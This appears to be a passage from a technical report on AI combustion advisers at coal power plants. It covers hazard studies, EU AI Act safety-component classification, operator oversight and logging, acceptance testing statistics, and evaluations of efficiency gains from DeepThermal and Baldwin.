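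The second figure also breaks an assumption behind the standards' failure percentages for each integrity level, which apply only to functions that have to act no more than once a year. For more frequent demands, IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour instead, and engineers would have to reassess the function.

Nearly all of the extra demands would end in a shutdown rather than an accident, but shutdowns are expensive. If a 600-megawatt unit stays off for 12 hours and loses a margin of $20 per megawatt-hour, the shutdown costs $144,000. At the earlier estimate of $45 an hour, the adviser would need 3,200 hours, or about 133 days, to save that much.

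A plant should therefore reopen its hazard study when it installs an adviser, even though the protection system stays the same. For each limit the adviser could move the plant closer to, engineers need to ask how often the protection system will now act. If they are unsure, they can tighten the adviser's own limits until the plant regains its old margin.

### The EU AI Act's test for a safety component

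The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A Chinese or American developer selling an adviser to a European plant therefore has to apply the same high-risk test as a European developer.

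The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent harm to people or property, or to make such harm less likely or less serious;
- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The amendment adds that systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, user assistance or automation are not safety components. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its purpose.

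An adviser like DeepThermal probably falls outside the first part of the definition, because its purpose is to save fuel and reduce NOx. The word "solely" could still bring some products within it. If the adviser also tells operators to cool the coal stream leaving a mill before it overheats, that advice is meant to prevent a fire. The developer could avoid the problem by leaving such warnings to the alarm system, which is a better place for them anyway.

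The second part is harder to apply because bad advice can clearly contribute to an accident, but whether it "endangers" anyone depends on what other safeguards are in place. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the assessment should consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. A boiler's protection system, when working, is such a backup.

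The draft excludes systems that are merely supportive, informational or optimization-oriented, and it gives examples. The ones closest to an adviser are:

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Gives recommendations as an assistant and predicts energy consumption | No |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage, so that operators can take precautions | No |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
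| Analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes that may affect safety | No |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |

The second and third examples are hard to reconcile because in both, the software warns grid operators, who then decide what to do. TenneT's GridOptions tool, which recommends ways to prevent overloaded lines, could fall on either side of the boundary. A combustion adviser is further from that boundary because it doesn't monitor for dangerous conditions.

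The European Commission also states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a provider can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve each output. But one difference between the two traffic examples is whether the software itself makes the change. Advisory mode can therefore still affect the classification if it makes a failure less direct, which it would not do if operators approved outputs without reading them.

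The draft counts a system as high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity", an organization that a member state has designated under a separate directive on resilience. The same system is therefore not high-risk at a plant without that designation, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out. The draft also excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, which other EU law covers.

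The draft dates from May 2026, two months before the amendment. It concentrates on systems with a direct protective function and gives little help with systems that could qualify because of what happens when they fail. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. That version will not be binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission (2026) notes in the general part of the draft.

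An adviser used only to save fuel and reduce emissions, at a plant with independent protection, is therefore probably not a safety component. Its developer should still write down the reasoning, listing each way the advice could be wrong and the independent barrier that would stop that failure. If any failure has no such barrier, the developer should treat the system as high-risk.

The AI Act and the functional-safety standards can classify the same product differently. Many large generators use hydrogen for cooling, and a plant might install a display that predicts where a leak would spread. If a separate system handled the shutdown, the display would be outside the safety function under the standards. Its purpose would still be to reduce a danger to people, which is the first part of the EU's definition of a safety component.

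### Dates now in force

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III of the EU AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly later. If a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then, later units of the same model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. The amendment's explanation of the exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it doesn't settle whether retraining a policy every year counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

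In the EU, developers and plants must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with an adviser, whether or not the adviser is high-risk. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, and neither party has to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Training that shows operators what the adviser doesn't monitor, and lets them see it fail, would be a sensible way to comply.

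### Who is responsible for a change

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC leaves responsibility for functional safety with humans but doesn't specify which ones. It advises plants to define the duties of the AI developer, the control-system supplier and any company that integrates their products, so that it is clear who was responsible for what if an incident occurs.

The operator who enters a bad value is often the wrong person to blame. Suppose an engineer sets a damper's limit at 72% when it should be 60%, the adviser recommends 70%, and the operator enters it. The operator could not have seen the mistake on the screen. It is fair to hold operators responsible for following procedures and responding to what they can see, engineers for the limits and for deciding when the adviser may be used, and the developer for the policy and for reporting known faults.

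The guidance suggests handling recommendations from passive AI systems through the plant's existing process for managing changes. This works for advice to replace a pump, but not for combustion settings. An adviser that updates 30 values every ten minutes produces 2,160 values in a 12-hour shift, too many for an engineer to review individually. Engineers can instead approve the permitted values, step sizes and operating conditions once, in advance, and operators may then accept any advice within those limits.

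CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that require developers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, including signs that appear after the sale. For example, if a developer finds that its policy recommends too little air with wet coal at one plant, other plants using the same software need to know. They also recommend contract terms on when the plant may switch off AI features and whether the product can run without a continuous internet connection.

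If an adviser is high-risk under EU law, the Act adds specific duties. The 2026 amendment did not change them. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it is not working properly;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
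- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, particularly if it gives recommendations. An on-screen notice would be a weak way to meet this requirement. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, half of the students with a comparable aid followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. Under Article 26, the plant must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and an operator who needs a manager's permission to ignore the adviser doesn't have that authority.

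A plant can also take on the developer's duties by accident. If it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk, European Union law treats the plant as the provider. An engineer might do this by using an efficiency adviser's predictions to decide when to start an emergency procedure. The original developer must then supply documents, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Plants should look for that restriction in the contract before they adapt the software.

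A new EU directive on product liability, unlike the AI Act, partly decides who pays for damage. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a defective adviser helped to injure a worker, the worker could claim against its developer, and the developer's liability to that worker would not be reduced if an operator had also made a mistake. Leaving the final decision to an operator therefore protects a developer less, legally, than it may seem. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so the owner of a damaged boiler would have to rely on the contract with the developer.

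### What the plant must record

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, so that investigators can reconstruct what it did. They also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the log, separate from those of people and other machines.

Such a log is incomplete when operators enter the recommended changes by hand. If an operator follows advice to open a damper from 45% to 52%, the DCS records that the operator moved the damper, but not that software recommended the move. An investigator could later mistake a faulty recommendation for the operator's own mistake. The plant should keep the adviser's log and the DCS log on the same clock and link each recommendation to the change that followed, as in the override record described earlier.

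Under the AI Act, a high-risk system has to record events automatically, and the plant has to keep the logs for at least six months. That is short for a boiler, because a fault that appears only with wet winter coal may return a year later, after the plant has deleted the evidence. Keeping the logs longer takes little storage. A system that records 170 state values and 50 recommended settings every 30 seconds, at eight bytes each, produces less than two gigabytes a year. The plant should also keep every version of the policy and its limits, because without them nobody can repeat a calculation to find out why it went wrong.

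These records describe operators as well as equipment, and Annex III of the AI Act also lists AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. An adviser that counts overrides for the whole crew is unlikely to fall into this category. A second model that used the same logs to score each operator probably would, and would then be high-risk even if the adviser was not. Scoring would also give operators a reason to accept advice they doubted, which would make the records less reliable.

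### When the plant must switch it off

Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC advises plants to set thresholds below which they return to conventional control, and to include AI failures in their existing safety and incident procedures. It gives no values for the thresholds. Each plant has to set its own, because the tolerable error depends on the equipment and how close it runs to its limits.

A plant can base one threshold for suspending the advice on the adviser's own predictions. Suppose the display gives a range for carbon monoxide that should contain the measured result nine times out of ten. In 40 accepted changes, about four results should fall outside the range. If the range is correct and the results are independent, ten or more will fall outside it in only about one in 200 such sets. A plant that suspends the advice at ten would seldom suspend it without cause, and would detect a serious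 problem within days if operators accept several changes per shift.

Some events justify suspending the advice without any statistics:

| Event | Response | Condition for using the advice again |
|---|---|---|
| The protection system acts soon after an accepted change | The shift supervisor suspends all advice | Engineers have found the cause and shown that it won't recur |
| The developer reports bad advice in certain conditions | Engineers block advice in those conditions | A corrected version has passed the plant's tests |
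| Security staff find signs of tampering | They disconnect the adviser | Staff have restored a known good copy |
| Operators can no longer run the unit well without it | Managers limit its use | Operators have practised and passed a test |

The last row is based on CISA's warning that staff may lose the skills they need to run equipment when the AI is unavailable. A plant whose staff have lost those skills has no real fallback, because it can't safely switch the adviser off.

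Under the AI Act, a plant must stop using a high-risk system and inform the developer and the authorities if it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. If an adviser is not in the high-risk category, the plant decides whether to stop using it, subject to its ordinary safety duties.

### Grid, nuclear and Chinese rules

Industry-specific rules depend mostly on what a system can affect and how it connects to the plant, and much less on whether it uses AI. They matter most for the network design. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to push data out and to use one-way transfers to business networks.

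The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory cyber security standards for the high-voltage grid in North America. They cover a device if its loss, failure or misuse would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes. An adviser on a separate screen is normally not covered, because a person has to act first, but a closed-loop optimizer that could trip a unit might be. Stricter rules apply to shared systems that could affect 1,500 megawatts or more within that time. The three units at Baldwin totaled nearly 1,800 megawatts, so a single closed-loop system running all of them would have needed a careful assessment.

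The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a strategic plan for AI in 2023 that sorts uses of AI into four levels of autonomy. At the two lowest levels, the machine assists or augments a human decision. At the third, it makes decisions under human supervision, and at the fourth, it acts alone. The plan associates greater autonomy with closer regulatory scrutiny. An adviser belongs at one of the two lowest levels. US rules have also long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, which makes advisory mode the natural choice in a nuclear plant. The display guidelines in NUREG-0700 would apply to the adviser's screen.

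China's energy regulator, the National Energy Administration, oversees a 2024 regulation on the security of power control systems. It requires plants to keep their control network separate from their management network, with approved one-way devices between them. A system like DeepThermal can receive plant data on the management side and show its advice there. The rules restrict data going the other way much more tightly, which makes it harder to show recommended values on the DCS screens. But a 2025 government policy encourages energy companies to adopt AI, including in power generation.

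### When advice amounts to control

Developers can reasonably say that advisory mode lowers the regulatory burden. An adviser that only displays numbers is easier to keep outside the safety function, is less likely to count as high-risk in the EU, and falls at the lower end of the NRC's scale. CISA and its partners also reserve their strongest cautions for AI that acts directly on the controls.

The objection to these rules is that they assume the operator makes the decision. If operators carry out 98% of the recommendations within a few seconds of seeing them, the adviser is effectively controlling the boiler and the operators are only passing on its commands. Wrong advice reaches the equipment almost as often as it would in closed-loop mode.

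Hazard studies offer a way to put numbers on this disagreement. Engineers commonly assume that a trained operator who responds to a clear alarm, with enough time, prevents nine out of ten accidents, and they rarely assume more. An operator checking advice has no alarm to prompt them. Suppose that four harmful recommendations a year get past the software checks:

| Who stands between the advice and the boiler | Harmful changes per year |
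|---|---|
| Nobody (closed-loop mode) | 4 |
| An operator who catches half, like the students with a comparable aid | 2 |
| An operator who catches nine out of ten | 0.4 |

The operator in the second row halves the risk, which is useful but less than a level 1 safety function would provide. For most plants, the realistic figure lies between the last two rows, and they can locate it by running drills with deliberately wrong advice. In the earlier example, ten operators followed about 13 of 40 wrong recommendations, so they reduced harmful changes by a factor of three.

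An adviser's legal category does not determine its physical risk. A plant may accept the lighter legal duties that come with advisory mode, but its hazard study should still assume that operators will carry out whatever the adviser recommends. The study should lower the estimated risk only as far as the plant's own drills support.

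## Acceptance tests for safe operation

Before operators start to depend on an adviser, the plant has to test whether its advice is safe to follow. No single standard covers all of this testing. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend trying the AI first on computers used only for testing, then on realistic systems that include real control hardware, and only then in the working plant. Control-system suppliers and their customers also run formal tests at the supplier's premises and at the plant. With replay, shadow mode and a supervised trial, there are seven stages in total. The signatories in the table are one reasonable choice.

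| Stage | What it tests | Who signs | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored data | Recommendations for recorded plant states | Developer and the plant's process engineer | A value outside its limits, or advice the engineer can't justify |
| Simulator | The results of following the advice, including during faults | Process engineer | A simulated trip or broken limit |
| Hardware in the loop | Timing and lost signals, with real control equipment and a simulated boiler | Control engineer | A late or missing fallback |
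| Factory test | The complete system against its written specification | Supplier and plant owner | Any open fault that affects safety |
| Site test | The installed system, with the plant's own signals, network and screens | Control engineer and security staff | A wrong signal, or a connection the design doesn't allow |
| Shadow mode | Recommendations on live data | Process engineer and operations manager | An unsafe recommendation |
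| Supervised advisory trial | Operators using the advice, with an engineer present | Operations manager and safety engineer | Unsafe advice that operators accept, or a boiler response far from the prediction |

The tests a system must repeat after a repair depend on what was changed. A replaced cable requires only a new site test, but a retrained policy has to start again at replay, because it may now fail in cases the old one passed.

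### Replay favours policies that copy past operators

In a replay, engineers feed recorded plant states to the adviser and examine its recommendations. The records must come from a period the developers did not use for training, or the policy will look better than it is. Replay suits any test that depends only on the recommendation, such as checking whether a recommended value is within its limits. Engineers can also alter the records, for example by freezing the oxygen reading, to check that the adviser withholds its advice.

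Replay is much less useful when a recommendation differs from what operators did, because the log contains only the results of the operators' settings. Suppose engineers replay 1,000 states after which the plant ran safely. Policy A recommends nearly the same settings as the operators in 900 of them, and policy B in 100. The engineers can count 900 of A's recommendations as safe, but only 100 of B's. B may be dangerous, or it may have found better settings that nobody had tried. A policy that always recommended what the operators had done would get a perfect score without giving them any useful advice.

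The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* argues that scoring policies statistically on old records could make deployment less risky, since plants already have the records. But when a policy departs far from past practice, the records contain almost no data for scoring it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts offline policies with ordinary machine learning, where developers can measure accuracy on records they have set aside.

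A plant should therefore not require a learned policy to reach a minimum level of agreement with past operators. It can instead use disagreements to choose cases for review, starting with the recommendations that depart furthest from past practice.

### Testing in a simulator

A simulator shows what happens after operators follow the advice, but only as accurately as it models the plant. If engineers test a policy in the same simulator they used to train it, they will miss any errors the policy learned from the simulator.

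GE Research's *Transient Efficiency, Flexibility, and Reliability Optimization of Coal-Fired Power Plants* (2023) shows how much a second simulator can reveal. The project used a simplified model of an 820-megawatt coal unit to develop a predictive controller, which the engineers first tested on the same model. In that test, the controller followed load changes of 4% a minute between full and half load without overshooting.

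The engineers then tested the new controller on a far more detailed model that included the unit's existing boiler controls. Those controls made the coal flow jump at the end of each load change, and the new controller had no information about this logic. The output wavered after the ramp down, more so when the engineers set the controller to put more weight on saving coal. They reduced the problem by retuning the software that estimates the plant's state. Tests on the simplified model could not have exposed the problem, because that model did not contain the boiler logic.

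A simulator can match measurements closely and still be untrustworthy. On the factory heating network studied by Lademann and colleagues, the learned policy lost the advantage it had shown in simulation, even though engineers had calibrated the simulator carefully. During calibration, several parameters had ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges. This was a warning sign, because it suggests that the parameters were compensating for something missing from the model. An engineer who signs for the simulator stage should ask to see any such parameters.

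### Hardware in the loop

"Hardware in the loop" means that real control equipment runs against a simulated plant. Suppliers use the term loosely, so plant staff should ask which equipment was real. GE Research had planned to run its controller on a separate small computer but could not connect that computer to the company network, so it ran the controller in a virtual machine on the same PC as the simulated plant. The test showed that the software could finish its calculations about three times faster than necessary, but it did not involve a real boiler controller or plant wiring.

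A much more demanding test comes from nuclear research. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, tested the digital system that shuts down a research reactor in Idaho when conditions in one of its experiments become abnormal. They worked as follows:

1. They took the 200 most likely combinations of equipment failures from the reactor's risk study.
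2. They drew 10,000 cases from these, choosing each combination as often as the study expected it to occur.
3. They varied the details. For example, a failing valve could take anywhere from 15 to 45 seconds to close.
4. A physical simulation turned each case into pressures, temperatures and flows over time.
5. A test computer sent these to a copy of the control system as electrical signals and recorded when it ordered a shutdown.

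The first run produced 27 late shutdown signals and 964 early ones. Much of the error came from the test itself. The researchers had added artificial noise to the signals and assumed that the control system took 0.3 seconds for each cycle, when the time varied between 0.1 and 0.3. They removed the noise, recalibrated the equipment and ran all 10,000 cases again. This time the shutdown signal had to come within half a second of the third consecutive reading beyond the limit. The second run produced 45 late signals and 16 early ones, which the researchers traced to small inaccuracies in the modules that convert the signals. After correcting for these, they found no late signals and four slightly early ones.

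The researchers counted this as no failures in 10,000 cases. Their explanation is convincing, because every late signal came from the same type of temperature channel and every early one from the same type of pressure channel. But the first run also contained one apparent failure to shut down, which they could not reproduce and attributed to the test equipment. They estimated the failure rate as (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *x* is the number of failures in *n* tests. With no failures, that is about 1 in 10,000. Counting the disputed case would double the estimate for the first run. A plant should write down in advance what counts as a failure and who decides doubtful cases, because one such decision can affect the estimate as much as thousands of tests.

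### Factory and site tests

IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) is the international standard for the next two stages. In a factory test, usually at the supplier's premises, the parties check that the system matches its specification. In a site test, they check the installation. The standard's checklists include restarting the system, switching to backup hardware, raising alarms and showing each signal in the right place on the screen. The parties record every problem in a "punch list", with the correction, the party responsible and the completion date.

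The standard excludes advanced process control, defined as automation beyond single control loops, including model-based software that directs a process. An adviser with a learned policy is similar enough that plant staff can't expect the standard to cover it. A certificate under the standard is evidence about the computers, connections and screens, but not about the adviser's recommendations. The standard also excludes the validation of safety systems and most of network security.

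A test against a specification can't find a mistake in the specification, such as a wrong damper limit, so the process engineer needs to check the list of limits separately. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest asking suppliers whether their tests depended on particular operating system versions or communication protocols, because a result from a different setup may not hold at the plant.

In the most useful and most tedious site test for an adviser, technicians apply a known value to each of the 100 to 170 inputs and confirm that it reaches the right place in the policy. Range checks will not reveal that someone has swapped two similar oxygen probes, because both readings will look normal.

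### What shadow mode can't show

Shadow mode uses live data, so it reveals problems that may not appear in stored records, such as signals that arrive late. It also shows how often the adviser withholds advice without good reason. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise comparing false positives with the base rate of true ones. Suppose 0.5% of updates contain a sensor fault, and the adviser withholds advice on 99% of these but also on 2% of normal updates. Out of 10,000 updates, it would withhold advice correctly on about 50 and wrongly on 199. About four out of five messages reporting a faulty sensor would be wrong, and operators would soon stop believing them.

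In shadow mode, nobody carries out the policy's recommendations, so the boiler responds only to the operators' settings. Suppose the flue gas contains 3.2% oxygen and the policy recommends 2.7%. The oxygen stays at 3.2%, and the policy repeats its recommendation every ten minutes, 48 times in eight hours. Carbon monoxide stays low throughout because nobody lowered the oxygen. The engineers have no evidence about whether 2.7% is safe, or about what the policy would recommend if carbon monoxide began to rise.

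This gap is worst for the policies with the largest expected benefits, because they change many settings and would take the plant into states where nobody has seen their advice. A policy that differs little from past practice would keep the plant in states that shadow mode has covered.

When operators happen to make a recommended move, engineers can compare the result with the prediction. These cases are useful but biased, because operators tend to lower the oxygen only when they already think it is safe.

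### The supervised advisory trial

The supervised trial is the first test of the full cycle, in which the advice changes the boiler's state and the policy bases its next advice on the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that starting from an offline policy does not avoid the safety problem. Once the policy's own actions generate new data, the system must meet the safety requirements of live control. Having an operator make each change by hand reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

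The same work recommends starting with a safety layer or limited authority. At a power plant, the trial could begin with small adjustments to one group of settings, at steady load and on day shifts, with an engineer beside the operator. The plant would add load changes and further settings only after a set number of adjustments had gone as predicted. The engineer should not press the operator to accept advice, because rejected recommendations are also trial results.

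### A sample set of pass criteria

The figures below are examples, and a plant would set its own from its hazard study.

| Requirement | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| No displayed value outside its limits | Every case at every stage | No exceptions |
| Correct behaviour with failed sensors | Engineers remove, freeze or shift one reading at a time, in 300 cases | The adviser withholds its advice and names the reading, within one minute if it is missing and ten if it is frozen |
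| No advice during trips and rapid load changes | 50 simulated trips and 50 fast load changes | Advice disappears within five seconds of a trip signal, or before the load has moved 5 megawatts |
| Fallback within a set time | Engineers stop the whole adviser, the policy alone and the data feed, 20 times each | The DCS blocks new changes within 30 seconds, and old advice leaves the screen within two minutes |
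| Operators detect wrong advice | Ten operators each receive 40 recommendations on a simulator, four of them deliberately wrong | The crew rejects at least 36 of the 40 wrong ones and accepts at least 80% of the good ones |

The repeated fallback tests should start at random moments because a system's response time can depend on where it is in its cycle, as the reactor test showed. A single good result may be due to lucky timing.

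The tests should also cover what happens after a fallback. On the heating network described by Lademann and colleagues, the ordinary rules took over whenever the heat store's temperature left its permitted range, which was 45°C to 85°C during production. The learned policy resumed automatically once the temperature recovered. If the policy caused the problem, such a system could keep switching between the two, so a power plant's test should confirm that the adviser stays off until an operator restarts it.

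An adviser that never shows any advice would meet the first four requirements. The plant therefore also needs to require a minimum availability, such as valid advice 80% of the time at steady load.

Even a good result in the operator drill leaves considerable doubt about a crew's true miss rate. If a crew rejects 36 of 40 wrong recommendations, and the cases are independent, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 21%. A hazard study that assumes operators catch nine out of ten wrong recommendations would need a larger drill to support that assumption.

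### How many cases are enough

Suppose an adviser makes an unsafe recommendation with probability *p* in each independent case. The probability of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case is unsafe, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the plant needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. If the developers retrain the policy to correct the fault, the count starts again with new cases.

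The bound applies only to unsafe recommendations that the reviewers would recognize. If they would recognize half, the bound on all unsafe recommendations doubles, so 3,000 cases in which they found none show only that the rate is below 1 in 500.

An adviser that updates every ten minutes makes 144 recommendations a day, so at a rate of 1 in 1,000 it would make an unsafe one about once a week. To support the figure of four a year in the earlier hazard example, tests would have to show a rate below 1 in 13,000, which takes about 39,000 cases.

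These numbers seem easy to reach, because a policy that makes a recommendation every 30 seconds produces 2,880 a day. But the boiler hardly changes in 30 seconds, so successive recommendations are nearly the same case. A common approximation for the number of independent cases is

*n* × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one result and the next. If ρ is 0.98, a day's 2,880 recommendations are worth about 29 independent ones, and 3,000 cases take 103 days instead of just over one.

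Waiting 103 days isn't a good solution either. Chu and colleagues point out that software faults are deterministic, so the same conditions trigger the same failure every time. Likewise, a policy that gives safe advice at steady full load will keep doing so, and thousands more test cases like it will add little evidence that the policy is safe.

### Sampling by operating condition

It is better to divide the plant's operation into conditions and draw cases from each, as the reactor researchers did with combinations of failures. They drew cases in proportion to frequency, which gives the right overall rate but few examples of rare conditions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, also applies the 3/*n* rule to subgroups such as patients of one age or sex, and a plant can apply it to each operating condition. In this invented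 example, the second set has extra cases for the last three conditions.

| Condition | Share of running time | Cases drawn by time | Upper bound | Cases with extra sampling | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady high load | 60% | 1,800 | 0.17% | 1,800 | 0.17% |
| Steady low load | 25% | 750 | 0.4% | 750 | 0.4% |
| Changing load | 12% | 360 | 0.8% | 900 | 0.33% |
| Mill starting or stopping | 2.5% | 75 | 4% | 600 | 0.5% |
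| Faulty sensor | 0.5% | 15 | 18% | 300 | 1% |
| Total | 100% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 4,350 | 0.1% |

If every case is safe, both sets show that the overall rate of unsafe recommendations is below 1 in 1,000. But with the first set, nearly one recommendation in five could be unsafe when a sensor is faulty, and there would still be a 5% chance that every case in the test would be safe. The extra 1,350 cases reduce the upper bound on the unsafe rate with a faulty sensor to 1%.

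One year of unused records could supply most of these cases. In this example, a unit that runs all year spends about 5,260 hours at steady high load, so 1,800 cases can be almost three hours apart. If mill changes take up 2.5% of the year and each lasts 20 minutes, there are about 650 of them. Engineers can create the sensor faults by altering normal records. They should spread the cases over seasons and types of coal, and take only one from each episode.

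All of this applies to replay, with the limits described above. No plant could try 4,350 independent cases in a supervised trial, so there will always be much less evidence about what happens when operators follow the advice.

### What DeepThermal's acceptance tells a reader

Zhan and colleagues, who developed DeepThermal, write that it "ensures safe operation in all these four power plants" (Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Huadian Xinzhou Guangyu) and that it passed project acceptance checks by industry experts. The paper gives no acceptance criteria, describes no failures and does not count the recommendations that operators rejected. It reports that the experts thought highly of the system's innovation and effectiveness, which are different from safety.

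*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests asking two questions when a study reports no harm. The first is how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and the second is how many patients they followed and for how long. For DeepThermal, nobody has published an answer to the first question, and the answer to the second is incomplete. The paper gives results for six tests at two of the plants, at load settings from 200 to 310 megawatts, which together lasted at most about nine hours. Even if nobody saw an unsafe recommendation in that time, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe recommendations would be one every three hours. The plants probably used the system for much longer, but the paper does not give the hours.

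Safe operation of the plant is also weak evidence that the policy is safe, because operators could reject its recommendations. The boilers would have run just as safely whether the operators had to reject fifty bad recommendations or none.

A reader can reasonably conclude that four plants were willing to accept the system, and that skilled operators could use it at fairly steady load without a reported accident. This matters because many learned controllers are never used outside a simulator. But the evidence provides no figure for another plant's hazard study, and that plant would still need to run all its own tests. The developers could have published far more useful data without revealing how the policy works, namely how many recommendations were shown, how many were rejected and how many were later judged unsafe in each operating condition.

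## Measuring whether the advice improved the plant

An adviser can pass every safety test and still save no fuel, so a plant has to measure the benefit separately. This is hard because the expected gain is only about half a percent, and day-to-day changes in weather, coal and load can affect efficiency by more than that. The main published results come from DeepThermal, Baldwin and the American power company Vistra. In each case, people who had helped build the system reported the results.

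### DeepThermal's field tests

Zhan and colleagues had operators adjust the boiler according to DeepThermal's recommendations for one to about two hours, then compared the highest combustion efficiency reached with the starting value. They tested the system at all four plants and published results from two.

| Plant | Load (MW) | Length of test | Largest gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
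| Nanning | 270 | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 250 | 63 minutes | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 200 | 79 minutes | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 300 | 125 minutes | 0.51 |

The gains average about 0.5 points and don't seem to have come with higher NOx emissions. NOx fell from 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre in the 200-megawatt test and stayed fairly stable in at least four of the others.

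The main weakness is that these are maximum gains. Measured efficiency fluctuates even when nobody touches the controls, so the highest value in an hour will nearly always exceed the first. Suppose an hour contains 12 independent readings that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest is then on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the test would show a gain of about 0.33 points from advice that did nothing. For the same reason, gains in all six tests are much weaker evidence than they would be if the developers had compared averages.

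The exhaust temperatures suggest that part of the gain was real. The share of the fuel's heat that leaves in the dry exhaust gas is

*m* × *c* × (*T*gas − *T*air) / *H*,

where *m* is the mass of gas per kilogram of coal, *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of gas by one degree, and *H* is the heat in a kilogram of coal. The Bureau of Energy Efficiency's *Energy Performance Assessment of Boilers*, an Indian government guide, works through an example with *m* = 7.54, *c* = 0.23 and *H* = 3,501 (in kilocalories). With these values, the 8.6°C of cooling in the 200-megawatt test is worth 0.43 of the reported 0.65 points. In the 250-megawatt test the gas cooled by 9.8°C, which is worth 0.49 of the reported 0.56. The boiler in the example uses a lot of excess air, so the true figures for Langfang are probably somewhat lower. The check is not fully independent either, because plants commonly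 calculate efficiency from the exhaust temperature. A faulty thermometer would then distort both.

Even if the boiler became more efficient, the tests can't show that the advice was the cause, because there was no comparison period without it. Cleaning soot off the boiler tubes also cools the exhaust gas, for example, and Zhan and colleagues do not report when operators last cleaned them. The operators were also giving combustion far more attention than usual, and a skilled operator who spent an hour tuning the boiler without software might well have found some of the same savings.

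The tests were also too short to show whether the gains lasted. A setting that saves fuel for an hour may let soot build up and waste fuel the next day. The tests show that operators following DeepThermal could reach a higher efficiency for a time, but the results are a poor basis for estimating a year's coal savings.

### Baldwin's year-long comparison

The data from Baldwin cover a much longer period. James and colleagues compared hours when the closed-loop optimizers were off, in the year to April 2006, with hours when they were on, in the year to early 2008. They included only hours when the load was above 600 megawatts. In the table, heat rates are in Btu per kilowatt-hour, and a negative change is an improvement.

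| Unit | Optimizers off | Optimizers on | Measured change | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,931 | 9,882 | −0.50% | −0.80% |
| 2 | 10,171 | 10,090 | −0.80% | −0.91% |
| 3 | 10,021 | 10,053 | +0.32% | −0.30% |
| Average | | | −0.33% | −0.67% |

The adjusted figures are meant to remove the effects of load, weather and the pressure in the condenser, where steam turns back into water. James and colleagues trained one neural network on the "off" hours and another on the "on" hours, both to predict heat rate from these conditions. They then gave both networks the 2007 conditions and compared the predictions. Including hours down to 550 megawatts raised the average improvement to 0.70%.

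Some adjustment is necessary, but this one doubles the average gain and turns a loss on Unit 3 into an improvement. The network trained on the "on" hours should roughly reproduce the heat rate measured in those hours. It does so on Unit 1, but its average is 0.38% too low on Unit 2 and 0.63% too high on Unit 3. The 2007 conditions may have included hours that the measured averages left out, which could explain part of the mismatch. Still, these errors are comparable to the effect the networks are supposed to measure, and James and colleagues give no margin of error.

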